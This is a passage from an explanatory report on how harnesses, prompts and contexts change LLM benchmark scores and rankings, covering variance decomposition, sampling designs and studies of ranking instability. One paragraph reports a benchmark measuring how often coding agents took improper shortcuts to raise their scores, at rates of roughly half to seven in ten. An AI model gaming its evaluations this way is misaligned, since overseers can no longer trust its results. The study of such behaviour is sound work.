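Evaluators can't assume that a harness will have the same effect on another benchmark, even with the same model. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent on Liu and Han's hardest tasks, and less than 2 points higher on the rest. On DeepSWE, a different coding benchmark, it scored 65.5% in OpenCode and 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent, according to the developer's report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The report calls the model's performance robust across harnesses, but an 8.7-point difference is enough to change its place in many rankings.

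The harness can matter more when the context window is small. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited an agent to a 20,480-token context window and compared two versions of one harness. One kept the whole conversation, and the other shortened old tool results and stepped in when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The agent solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second.

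### Cost

The harness often affects cost more than success. At every step the model has to read the preamble and the conversation so far. If the preamble has P tokens and each step adds g more, the total input over n steps, leaving out the task itself, is

nP + g × n(n − 1)/2

In Liu and Han's study, the preamble, P, was 16,600 tokens for Claude Code and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the hardest tasks, the agent took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. Assuming for illustration that each step added 500 tokens, the totals would be 4.4 million for Claude Code and 5.0 million for mini-SWE-agent. Mini-SWE-agent would use more tokens despite its smaller preamble because the conversation grows with every extra step, which matches what Liu and Han observed. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code cost about three times as much per solved task as OpenCode, whereas with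 Claude Opus 5.5 the three harnesses' costs per attempt differed by less than 10%.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports a far larger gap. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another harness, Goose, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. However, Goose's figures work out to about 750 tokens per step with one of the models, less than mini-SWE-agent's preamble alone. That is implausibly low for a harness that also puts a list of the project's files in the prompt. Goose probably counts tokens differently, so the true gap may be much smaller.

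### A shared harness or each developer's own

An evaluator comparing models from several developers can run them all in one harness or run each in its developer's harness. SILT chose a shared harness because testing everyone's models in one company's product would give that company a "home advantage". Commercial harnesses also change often, sometimes without notice, so the same model could score differently on two runs.

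But a shared harness can also favour some models. Developers now train their models to use their own harness's tools, and a model may do worse with unfamiliar ones. *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) found that open models trained on records of agents at work scored much lower when the harness changed. One model trained with the OpenHands harness solved 49.7% of SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands and 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Another fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls.

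Thangarajah and colleagues attribute this to the extra training, since the original models' scores varied by fewer points. But the training may be only part of the explanation, because one original model, Qwen3-32B, lost 72% of its score in mini-SWE-agent, falling from 29.0% to 8.0%, while the first model lost 59%. Mini-SWE-agent seems to have suited some of these models badly even before the extra training.

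The developer's harness seems to give leading commercial models a smaller advantage. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) compared these two products with METR's general-purpose harnesses. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled the results, Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code in 50.7% of samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was significant. METR suggests that developers build these products for people who check in on the work, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help even though there was no user.

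The advantage may be larger when the test includes skill files. *SkillsBench* ran three models both in OpenHands and in their developers' harnesses:

| Model | No skills, OpenHands | No skills, developer's | With skills, OpenHands | With skills, developer's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 51.5% | 46.8% | 67.3% | 66.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 53.1% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 33.8% | 36.0% | 52.8% | 60.8% |

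With skills, GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 14.2 points in the shared harness and by 5.3 when each model ran in its developer's harness. Differences of a few points are uncertain with 87 tasks, but switching from the shared harness to their developers' harnesses raised Claude's and Gemini's scores by about 8 points each with skills, and by only 1 or 2 without them. The developers' harnesses may be better at getting their own models to use skills.

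Evaluators also have to choose a harness when they measure behaviour. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested how often agents took improper shortcuts to raise their scores. When the harness changed from the developer's own to OpenCode, the rate rose from 50.9% to 58.0% for GPT-5.4 and fell from 71.1% to 67.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but neither change was significant.

As with prompts, the choice of harness depends on the target score. A shared harness suits a common-context score. For an elicited score, the evaluator can use practice tasks to choose between the two harnesses. For an in-use score, the evaluator should test the harness that users have and record its version.

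Evaluators who can run only one full test can still run a sample of tasks in a second harness. By Liu and Han's calculations, a sample of 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and even 445 tasks would reliably detect only differences of about 5 points or more. A small sample can still expose a harness that cuts off replies or can't parse a model's tool calls, especially if the evaluator reads the failed attempts.

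## Measuring how far a score depends on its context

Changing the solved examples, the separator or the harness can move a score by several points. The margin of error published with a score usually doesn't include this variation. An evaluator who tests 500 questions with one prompt can calculate how much the score might vary with another 500 questions, but not with another prompt. Measuring the effect of context requires results from several contexts and a way to separate that effect from other causes of variation.

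### Four sources of variation

Suppose the tutoring company wants to know how well a model solves word problems like the one about Janet's ducks. It has 500 problems and a large supply of contexts that it considers equally reasonable, such as prompts with different solved examples. Each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The result for problem i in context k is

result = overall average + aᵢ + bₖ + (ab)ᵢₖ + e

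Each of the last four terms has its own variance, which is the average squared distance from its mean. These are invented values:

| Source | Meaning | Variance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question (A) | Some problems are harder than others in every context | 0.15 | 39 points |
| Context (B) | Some contexts raise or lower the score across all problems | 0.0009 | 3 points |
| Question-by-context (AB) | A context helps with some problems and hurts on others | 0.03 | 17 points |
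| Sampling noise (E) | The model answers the same prompt differently on different runs | 0.06 | 24 points |

The four variances add up to 0.2409. For results of 0 or 1, the total variance equals p(1 − p), where p is the average accuracy, so these values correspond to a model that is right about 60% of the time. The 3-point standard deviation between contexts is plausible for small models, since the effects of example order and example choice in *Order Matters* would combine to about 3.0 points if they are independent.

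Psychologists have long used this kind of breakdown, called *generalizability theory*, for exams marked by several people. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) adapts it to language models that rate the responses of language learners.

### From single answers to the average

If the company runs n questions once in each of K contexts, the variance of the average score is

A/n + B/K + AB/(nK) + E/(nK)

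Adding questions reduces the A term, but adding contexts doesn't, because every context uses the same questions. Likewise, only adding contexts reduces the B term, because every question appears in the same contexts. Each new pairing of a question with a context adds a new sample of the interaction and the noise, so the AB and E terms shrink as the total number of pairs grows. If the company repeats every pair R times, the divisor for E becomes nKR and the other terms don't change.

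With 500 questions and one context, the sum is

0.0003 + 0.0009 + 0.00006 + 0.00012 = 0.00138

The square root gives a standard error of 3.7 points. The usual formula, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for independent questions, divides the variance of the 500 results by 500 and takes the square root. That variance is about 0.24, so the formula gives √(0.24/500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points. This includes A, AB and E, which all make results differ between questions. It misses B because the context shifted all 500 results together, which doesn't add to the spread between them.

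Miller recommends a larger standard error when questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. On DROP, a reading test with such groups, this correction tripled the standard error. When every question shares a context, the whole benchmark is one group. An evaluator can't estimate the variation between groups from a single group, so they need at least two contexts.

In this example, the context accounts for 0.4% of the variance of a single answer (0.0009/0.2409) but 65% of the variance of the average (0.0009/0.00138), because adding questions shrinks the other terms but not B. With 5,000 questions and one context, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.7 points, while the true standard error would still be 3.1 points.

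*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) showed the same thing with real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. Three language models judged 4,676 of these contests under five prompts. Messing then calculated ordinary 95% confidence intervals from one judge and one prompt, and checked how often they contained the average over all the judges and prompts. Coverage was reasonable with 100 contests, but with 2,000 the intervals contained that average only 78% of the time. The additional data had made the intervals narrower without moving their centre closer to the average.

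The company needs to include B in the margin of error, making it 3.7 points, if it wants to say how well the model solves these problems with any reasonable prompt. If it will always use this exact prompt, or reports only a common-context score, the right margin is 2.2 points.

### What different designs achieve

The company could spend its model calls in several ways:

| Design | Model calls | Standard error |
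|---|---|---|
| One context for all 500 problems | 500 | 3.7 points |
| The same context, run ten times | 5,000 | 3.6 |
| Ten contexts, with all 500 problems in each | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| Ten contexts, with 50 different problems in each | 500 | 2.4 |
| A fresh random context for each problem | 500 | 2.2 |
| Three fresh random contexts for each problem | 1,500 | 1.9 |

Running the same prompts ten times barely helps because it reduces only E. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calls E the prediction noise and A the data noise, and points out that rerunning the same questions can't reveal the data noise. In this example, scores from repeated runs would have a standard deviation of 1.1 points (√(0.06/500)), less than a third of the true standard error. Messing found that some agent benchmarks, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, report only this variation between runs.

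Setting the temperature to zero makes repeated runs agree, but it may not make the score more precise. Miller gives the example of a model answering true-or-false questions, where its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions. At an ordinary temperature, A is 1/12 and E is 1/6. At zero temperature, the model always gives its likelier answer, so E falls to zero and A rises to 1/4. The total is still 1/4, but the evaluator can no longer reduce any of it by averaging repeated runs.

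Using ten shared contexts reduces the standard error to 2.0 points but takes ten times as many runs. Using a fresh random context for each problem gives a standard error of √(0.2409/500) = 2.2 points with no extra runs. The 500 results then come from 500 independent contexts, so B averages out along with the other terms. The usual formula also becomes correct, because the spread of the results now includes the variation between contexts.

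### Instance-level randomisation

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Randomization*, proposed giving each question its own context. Their argument starts from covariance, which measures how far two results rise and fall together when the context changes. If V is the average variance of a single result and C is the average covariance between two questions in the same run, the variance of the run's score is

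V/n + C × (n − 1)/n

When all questions share one context, C equals B, and the formula gives 0.2409/500 + 0.0009 × 499/500 = 0.00138, as before. When each question gets a separate random context, a favourable draw for one question does not affect the next, so C is zero.

Researchers randomised the solved examples, the task description, the prompt format and the labels on the answer options. They needed about 3 runs to bring the standard deviation of the average down to 2 points, compared with 6.5 runs that varied only one part of the prompt. Some of that reduction came from varying more parts.

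The average correlation between questions fell from 0.457 to 0.119 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, and from 0.177 to 0.091 on Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles. These figures support the argument, but they can't be ordinary average correlations. With a variance of 0.204 for each result, a correlation of 0.457 would give the runs' scores a standard deviation of about 30 points, but in the same study GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 had standard deviations of only 2 to 4 points when the solved examples changed.

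Those two models' best and worst scores over eight sets of solved examples differed by 7 to 12 points. Li and colleagues report that the difference was significant in all six comparisons. But they picked the best and worst of eight runs before testing the difference, and doing that with runs that differed only by noise would typically give a p-value of about 0.04. Three of the six p-values were between 0.038 and 0.047. The two below 0.001, where the scores differed by 12 points, are much better evidence that the examples mattered.

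The main drawback, as with reshuffling the examples for every question, is that the evaluator can no longer tell how large B is. Grouping the answers by context afterwards doesn't help much. If ten contexts have 50 problems each, each group's score has a standard error of 6.9 points from the choice of problems and noise alone, which would hide a 3-point difference between contexts. To measure B, an evaluator has to run the same questions in several contexts.

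### How large the context effect is

*DOVE*, a 2025 dataset by Habba, Arviv and colleagues, contains more than 250 million answers from five open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The models answered 7,800 multiple-choice questions, each in 6,552 versions that combined six ways of labelling the options, seven separators, six orders for the options, 13 wordings and either zero or five solved examples.

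For OLMo, one of these models, accuracy on 100 HellaSwag questions ranged from 1% to 99% depending on the prompt. This range probably overstates how much scores vary across reasonable prompts. One of the six orders always puts the correct option first, so a model that always picked the first option would score 100% with that order. Averaging over the other prompt choices gives smaller effects, such as an 8-point gap between the best and worst wordings for Mistral 7B. Solved examples consistently narrowed the range of scores, but it still exceeded 20 points on every dataset in the main comparison.

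The dataset also suggests that the standard prompt is unrepresentative of the reasonable ones. Mistral's score with the original prompt was more than one standard deviation above its average over all prompts on 35 of MMLU's 57 subjects. A published score can therefore be higher than a typical prompt would give, as well as uncertain.

Models got some questions right under every prompt and others wrong under every prompt. Habba and colleagues suggest using the questions that a model always gets wrong to identify the limits of its ability. Such questions add to A but not to AB, because their results don't change with context.

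Estimates of how much of the variance comes from context seem inconsistent. Messing tested three models on 200 MMLU questions with four wordings and found that all the prompt terms together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the average. Accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3%. But *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) attributes more than half of the variance on MMLU to the prompt. Across its benchmarks, the share was roughly half for most open models and over 25% for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

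Most of the disagreement probably arises because the figures measure different things. Romanou and colleagues divided up the variance of single answers and counted everything that could change a question's result between prompts. They ran each prompt once, so their share includes E as well as B and AB, and they acknowledge that this makes it an upper limit. In the tutoring example, their method would give a share of 0.0909/0.2409 = 38%, although B is only 0.4%. Messing's figure describes an average over many questions and four prompts, in which AB and E have mostly cancelled out.

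The changes to the prompts also differed. Messing reworded the instructions, whereas Romanou and colleagues added typos, split words and inserted stray quotation marks. On average over six benchmarks, the most damaging word-level change lowered scores by 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 points for GPT-5. Paraphrases lowered Claude's score by less than half a point.

### Estimating the parts

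The company can estimate B from a table of results with the same 500 problems in every context. The scores of the contexts vary because of B, and also because AB and E haven't fully averaged out, so

B ≈ (variance of the contexts' scores) − (AB + E)/n

Question difficulty is the same in every context, so it doesn't appear in the estimate. Suppose ten contexts give scores with a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The estimated variance due to context is 0.033² − 0.09/500 = 0.00109 − 0.00018 = 0.00091, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 3.0 points.

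With one run per pair, an evaluator can't tell whether a changed answer comes from AB or from E, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs. An evaluator who only wants the standard error of a single-run design can skip the extra runs, because the formula divides AB and E by the same number and so requires only their sum. Repeated runs matter when the evaluator wants to know whether particular answers depend on the context.

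Real evaluations often have gaps, such as contexts that don't fit some questions. A *mixed model* can handle these. It is a regression that estimates some quantities individually, usually the ability of each language model, and treats others as random draws from a population, estimating only how much they vary. Questions and contexts belong in the random group if the evaluator wants to generalise beyond the ones in the test. For right-or-wrong results, a common form is

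log[p / (1 − p)] = ability + question + context + question-by-context

where p is the probability of a correct answer. This is a *generalized linear mixed model*. Working with log odds keeps p between 0 and 1. It also allows for the fact that a helpful context has less room to help on easy questions. The same shift in log odds that raises a question from 60% to 63% would raise one at 95% only to about 95.6%.

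Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend these statistical models to AI evaluators in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US standards institute NIST (NIST AI 800-3). They applied the method to 22 LLMs on three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, it often gave more precise estimates than simple averages but required more assumptions about the data.

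*Benchmark accuracy* is performance on exactly the questions in the test, while *generalized accuracy* is performance on the wider set of similar questions. An evaluator interested only in benchmark accuracy can leave A out of the margin of error, and one interested in only one prompt can leave out B.

The NIST analysis splits the variance into a part between questions and a part within them. The models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tests, but they answered individual questions more consistently when reading tables than when judging whether an argument was valid. To measure context dependence in the same way, an evaluator would add a context term to the statistical model and fit it to data from several contexts. The measured share of the variance also depends on the scale. When Messing refitted the MMLU results using log odds, the share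 from the prompt terms rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

### Adding meaningless text

A small B means the average score is stable, but individual answers may still depend heavily on the context. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, tested this by putting meaningless text before benchmark questions. They generated random strings of three to eight letters, removed any that were common English words, and joined the rest into ten contexts of 10,000 tokens each. They used 190 questions from GPQA and up to 500 each from MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA (a test of factual recall).

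Each model answered every question 20 times without the text and twice with each of the ten contexts, which makes 40 answers per question. For question i, the change is

Δᵢ = (accuracy with the text, averaged over the ten contexts) − (accuracy without it)

Zhang and colleagues then calculated two measures. *Instability* is the average size of the change, ignoring its direction:

instability = (|Δ₁| + |Δ₂| + … + |Δₙ|) / n

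*Worst-tail degradation* is the average loss on the tenth of questions where accuracy fell furthest. An invented test with ten questions shows how these differ from the change in the average score:

| Question | Without the text | With the text | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 30% | −60 |
| 2 | 40% | 80% | +40 |
| 3 | 50% | 70% | +20 |
| 4 to 10 | | | 0 |

The changes add up to zero, so the average score stays the same. But the instability is (60 + 40 + 20)/10 = 12 points, and the worst-tail degradation is 60 points, which is the loss on question 1.

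Both measures would be above zero even if the text had no effect. Two sets of 20 answers to the same prompt rarely have exactly the same accuracy. Ignoring the direction of these chance differences turns them all into apparent instability, and picking the worst tenth selects the unluckiest questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated this noise by drawing both sets from the answers without the text and calculating the measures as usual. They then subtracted the result. On GPQA, GPT-5.5 had a raw worst-tail degradation of 28.9 points, of which 16.8 were noise. These are the corrected results on GPQA for five of the eight models:

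| Model | Accuracy without the text | Change in average | Instability | Worst-tail degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 63.8% | +0.6 | 4.9 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1% | −0.8 | 6.2 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.0% | −0.2 | 3.0 | 7.7 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 50.7% | −3.0 | 11.3 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 57.2% | +8.5 | 13.6 | 21.5 |

GPT-5.5's average moved by at most 0.9 points on any of the four datasets. Mistral-Large-3's average on GPQA fell by only 3.0 points, but its score on the worst-affected tenth of questions (19 questions) fell by 53.2 points after noise correction. Before the correction, that drop was 65.3 points, which alone would lower the average by 6.5 points. Because the average fell by only 3.0, gains on the remaining questions must have offset the other 3.5.

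This is an effect of the AB term. In the tutoring example, the interaction has a standard deviation of 17 points on a single question, but it contributes only √(0.03/500) = 0.8 points to the standard error of the average. We should therefore expect a stable average from a long test, even if a model's individual answers are quite unstable. But a stable average isn't guaranteed. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained 8.5 points on GPQA from meaningless text, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 5.9 points on SimpleQA.

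The correction may remove too much. As a check, Zhang and colleagues used half of the answers to find the worst-affected questions and the other half to measure the loss, so that bad luck in the selection couldn't carry over into the measurement. The measured loss was 61.7 points for Mistral-Large-3 on GPQA, with a 95% interval from 40.0 to 74.8. The instability measure may also be too low, because it averages the changes over the ten contexts before taking the absolute value. A question that improves in five contexts and gets worse in the other five can therefore appear perfectly stable.

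### Which questions change

The affected questions differed almost completely between models. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' per-question changes averaged 0.00 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.02). The worst-affected tenth of questions for one model overlapped with that for another by 0.09 on average, compared with about 0.05 by chance. Overlap here is the number of questions in both groups divided by the number in at least one.

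Measurement noise can't explain the lack of correlation between models. When Zhang and colleagues split one model's answers into halves, the changes in the two halves had an average correlation of 0.73 on MMLU-Pro. Because the changes are repeatable for each model but not shared between models, an evaluator can't use one model to find a benchmark's fragile questions and remove them for all the others.

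The questions' wording didn't predict the changes either. Three other models rated each question for ambiguity, and their ratings were unrelated to the changes in GPT-5.4's results. A model's results were somewhat more likely to change on questions it answered correctly only some of the time without the text, but this didn't predict whether they would improve or worsen.

GPT-5.4 also changed its answers after random web pages and after a series of other questions, which are less artificial tests than meaningless text. The changes from different kinds of text had an average correlation of 0.37 on MMLU-Pro, so the questions on which a model's answers change are partly the same for each kind. Even ten tokens of meaningless text had some effect. A placebo run with neutral filler can therefore match the baseline's average score while changing many individual answers, so evaluators should compare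 the two runs question by question.

Most of these tests turned reasoning off or set it as low as possible, so the effects are probably larger than in ordinary use. Telling GPT-4.1 to think step by step lowered its instability on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and its worst-tail degradation from 19.7 to 6.4. A low reasoning setting also made GPT-5.4 much more stable. Raising the setting from medium to high didn't further reduce the loss on the worst tenth for GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5.

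### How many contexts to use

The choice of K depends on whether the evaluator wants a precise score or a measure of context dependence. For a precise score, each new model call should use a new question with its own random context while unused questions remain. After that, further calls should repeat the questions with new contexts. In Messing's simulated MMLU tests, a similar plan that used up the questions before adding prompts had about half the error of a single-prompt plan at larger budgets.

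For measuring context dependence, every question should run in every context. This also reduces the standard error, but less with each context. With the values from the tutoring example and 500 problems, the results are:

| Contexts (K) | Model calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 1,500 | 2.6 |
| 5 | 2,500 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 10,000 | 1.9 |
| No limit | | 1.7 |

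The context and question terms are equal when K = nB/A, which is 500 × 0.0009/0.15 = 3. With more than three contexts, the choice of questions matters more than the choice of contexts, and at K = 10 the context term is less than a third of the question term. A benchmark with 5,000 questions would need 30 contexts to make the two terms equal, because its question term is ten times smaller.

Five contexts may be enough for a decent average but too few to measure B well. If five contexts have a standard deviation of 3 points, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8 to 8.6 points. With ten contexts the range is 2.1 to 5.5, and with twenty it is 2.3 to 4.4. These ranges assume that the contexts' effects follow a bell curve. Ten contexts is a sensible minimum for a report that estimates context variance. Similar scores in two or three contexts aren't enough to show that context is unimportant;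 that requires an equivalence test.

A small pilot can show whether testing more contexts is worth the cost. Messing found that on AILuminate, a safety benchmark that uses language models as judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance and the wording of the prompt for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

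### Which contexts count as reasonable

A model's B depends on the set of contexts the evaluator samples from, and adding more unusual contexts will always make it larger. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* argues that choosing this set is a decision about what the score means. A reworded prompt that adds a new criterion for a good answer is a different test.

Messing requires every version of a prompt to keep the same task or marking criteria, inserted content, answer format, level of reasoning and scoring method. The company could therefore vary the solved examples, their order and the wording of the instructions. It would have to exclude an instruction to give only the answer, because that stops the model from reasoning. The diffusion model that scored 32 points lower on GSM8K with that instruction was in effect taking a different test.

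Romanou and colleagues use a looser rule. They accept a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to find it. They had a language model check a sample of the altered questions and three experts check the riskiest kinds, and 99.8% passed. A prompt full of typos meets this standard. It belongs in an in-use score if pupils make typos, but not in a comparison of mathematical reasoning.

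Contexts also shouldn't reveal the answer. One option order in *DOVE* could do so because it always puts the correct option first. The evaluator should decide which contexts to include before seeing any scores. Messing wrote a fifth prompt for MMLU that didn't tell the model to answer with a letter, and the length limit cut off many of the responses before they reached an answer. Messing excluded this prompt because it broke the rule about answer format. Including it and marking the unfinished responses wrong would have raised the share of the variance due to the choice of prompt from 2.7% to 70%.

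## Comparing models and reporting the result

The same context can help some models more than others, so changing the prompt can change which model ranks first.

### Rankings that move when the models don't

Researchers often measure how well two rankings agree with *Kendall's tau*, which compares the models in pairs:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, and reversed rankings have a τ of −1. Five models make ten pairs, so a τ of 0.2 means that six pairs kept their order and four swapped.

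In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) ranked 11 open models on MMLU and report that small changes to the test shifted models by as many as eight places. Yi-6B, for instance, dropped from third to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced the letters A to D, or when the model rated each answer without seeing the others.

One of their tables shows an even larger change. Llama-2-7B came last on the ordinary test, with 41.8%. It came first, with 66.4%, when the correct answer was always A, but scored only 23.4% when the answer was always D. The model was evidently strongly biased toward answering A. A sensible benchmark wouldn't put every correct answer in the same position, but the result shows how much a bias unrelated to knowledge can contribute to a score.

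Solved examples made little difference to these rankings, even when they came from the wrong subject. Alzahrani and colleagues report losses of 12 to 28 points when all five examples had the same correct letter, but these probably result from a mismatched comparison. The new scores cover three hard subjects, while the baselines appear to cover all of MMLU. Yi-6B has a baseline of 63.2%, but on those three subjects it scored only about 41% without examples and 36% to 39% with the same-letter examples.

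*State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) varied the wording of the instructions, using an average of 240 wordings per task for ten simple word tasks and 175 per task for 15 reasoning tasks. On one reasoning task, the model T0pp came first with one wording and ninth with another. In 15 of the 25 tasks, two of the wordings produced rankings that disagreed on the order of more pairs of models than they agreed on.

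These are extreme cases. The 175 wordings make 15,225 pairs, and each score came from only 100 questions, so some pairs would disagree badly by chance. A fairer summary is *Kendall's W*, which measures agreement across all the wordings at once, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. It was between 0.27 and 0.54 for the word tasks, so the rankings there were unreliable, and between 0.63 and 0.87 for the reasoning tasks, where they were moderately stable.

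### Newer models

Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, found similar changes in six later models. They started with the standard prompts from HELM, a public evaluation framework, and tried four other prompting methods on seven benchmarks. When each model had its best prompt, the ranking changed on five of the seven. These are three of the reversals:

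| Benchmark | Models | Standard prompt | Best prompt for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1%, 76.3% | 78.4%, 80.6% |
| GSM8K | Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o | 84.0%, 81.1% | 84.2%, 90.7% |
| MedCalc-Bench (medical calculations) | o3 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0%, 21.0% | 34.7%, 35.3% |

Each score has a margin of error of about 2 to 3 points, so chance could easily explain the MMLU-Pro reversal but not GPT-4o's 6.5-point lead on GSM8K. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude's final lead of 0.6 points is within the margin of error, but the disappearance of its 13-point deficit is strong evidence that the standard prompt had lowered Claude's score.

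Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, tested current models in October 2026. They used *prompt optimisers*, programs that search for better instructions or solved examples without changing the model's weights. Eight models tried to solve 559 chess puzzles, starting from the same one-sentence instruction. These are the results for the three strongest:

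| Model | Original prompt | After BootstrapFewShot | Best of six optimisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | 28.9% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 23.2% | 31.7% (original prompt) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 32.4% | 33.9% |

Lesort and colleagues say Flash Lite overtakes the other two models. Its gain of 7.6 points, or 42 puzzles, is well beyond the variation between runs. But a score near 33% on 559 puzzles has a standard error of 2 points, and the last column reports each model's score with the optimiser that gave it the highest test score. The evidence is therefore much stronger that Flash Lite caught up than that it moved ahead.

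The middle column involves no such picking. It shows results for BootstrapFewShot, which adds examples that the model has already solved. Flash Lite trailed Luna by 5.4 points with the plain instruction but led by 9.2 points with BootstrapFewShot, so an evaluator who had chosen this method in advance would have ranked Flash Lite above Luna.

A third replication, *Optimization before Evaluation* (Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues, 2026), compared model rankings before and after optimising the instructions for each model. The average τ over eight datasets was 0.23, so about four in ten pairs of models swapped order. The study tested only five models, all from 2024, and ran each optimisation once, so it is unclear how many of the swaps were noise.

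### Places and points

A tiny change in a model's score can move it many places in a ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models with three prompts and found that overall ranks shifted by up to seven places. The models in the middle were so close together that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 could move one several places. The typical model's score varied by 0.034 between prompts, while the gap between the best and worst models was 0.242. The strong and weak groups stayed apart under all three prompts.

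That probably explains most of the disagreement with *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025). The study reworded the questions of six benchmarks five times each. Most of the 34 models scored lower on the new wordings, but the rank correlation τ stayed above 0.9. The models' average scores ranged from 24% to 87%, so few pairs were close enough to swap ranks. Rankings would be less stable on a leaderboard of similar models, which are usually the ones buyers choose between.

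Rewording the grader's prompt can change how models rank, just as rewording the model's prompt can. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a language model to grade four models and varied the wording of the grader's instructions. When the grader judged whether answers to reading questions were correct, the average τ between rankings from different wordings was only 0.18. This figure is rough because four models make only six pairs, but a shared grader does not guarantee a stable ranking.

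### Why one prompt can favour a model

The MedCalc-Bench reversal happened because HELM's standard prompt didn't ask for reasoning. o3 Mini reasons before it answers even when not asked, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as tested, did so only when asked. Across all the models and benchmarks in the study, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average score from 61.4% to 66.2%. Then searching for better instructions and examples raised it only to 66.3%. A request to reason would therefore have removed most of the unfairness with little effort.

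A shared prompt can also favour the model it was developed on. Lesort and colleagues gave each model's optimised prompt to the others, and Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven.

Some prompts transfer better to other models. The one tuned for Jev 1.13, a system that picks from a list of legal moves, raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. It raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's score to 17.6%, above the 16.3% that the best optimiser had reached when working on DeepSeek directly. An evaluator who tunes prompts for several models should therefore try every candidate prompt on every model.

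### Equal tuning effort

Equal effort on each model's prompt is hard to guarantee because developers have little reason to work hard on a rival's. Meta acknowledges in its notes on the model Muse Spark that its tools and system prompts may not suit other companies' models, so those models may score below their best. A narrow lead for Muse Spark in Meta's own tests is therefore weak evidence that it is the better model.

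Some leaderboards allow unequal prompt tuning. MTEB, which ranks embedding models (models that turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search), lets contributors specify their own prompts. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated giving one model its best prompt while the others kept the default. The ranking changed meaningfully, so a single contributor who tunes a prompt in good faith can distort it.

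A prompt optimiser makes it easier to define equal effort for each model. Sadjoli and colleagues gave every model eight rounds of three optimisation steps, with five training examples per step, and accepted a new instruction only if it did better on up to 100 validation questions. The same settings may still help some models more than others. Their optimiser used suggestions from GPT-4o, and the one in the chess study used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which may write instructions that suit Gemini models particularly well. Repeating the search with another company's model in place of Gemini 3.5 Flash would test this.

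Evaluators should also let each model use the same number of tokens per answer, or report the difference. In the chess study, Luna generated about 1,500 tokens per move and Flash Lite generated 14. At the prices charged, Luna cost 11 times as much per move. Ranking the models by accuracy or by accuracy per dollar would be legitimate, but only the second ranking takes cost into account.

### The bias from reporting the best context

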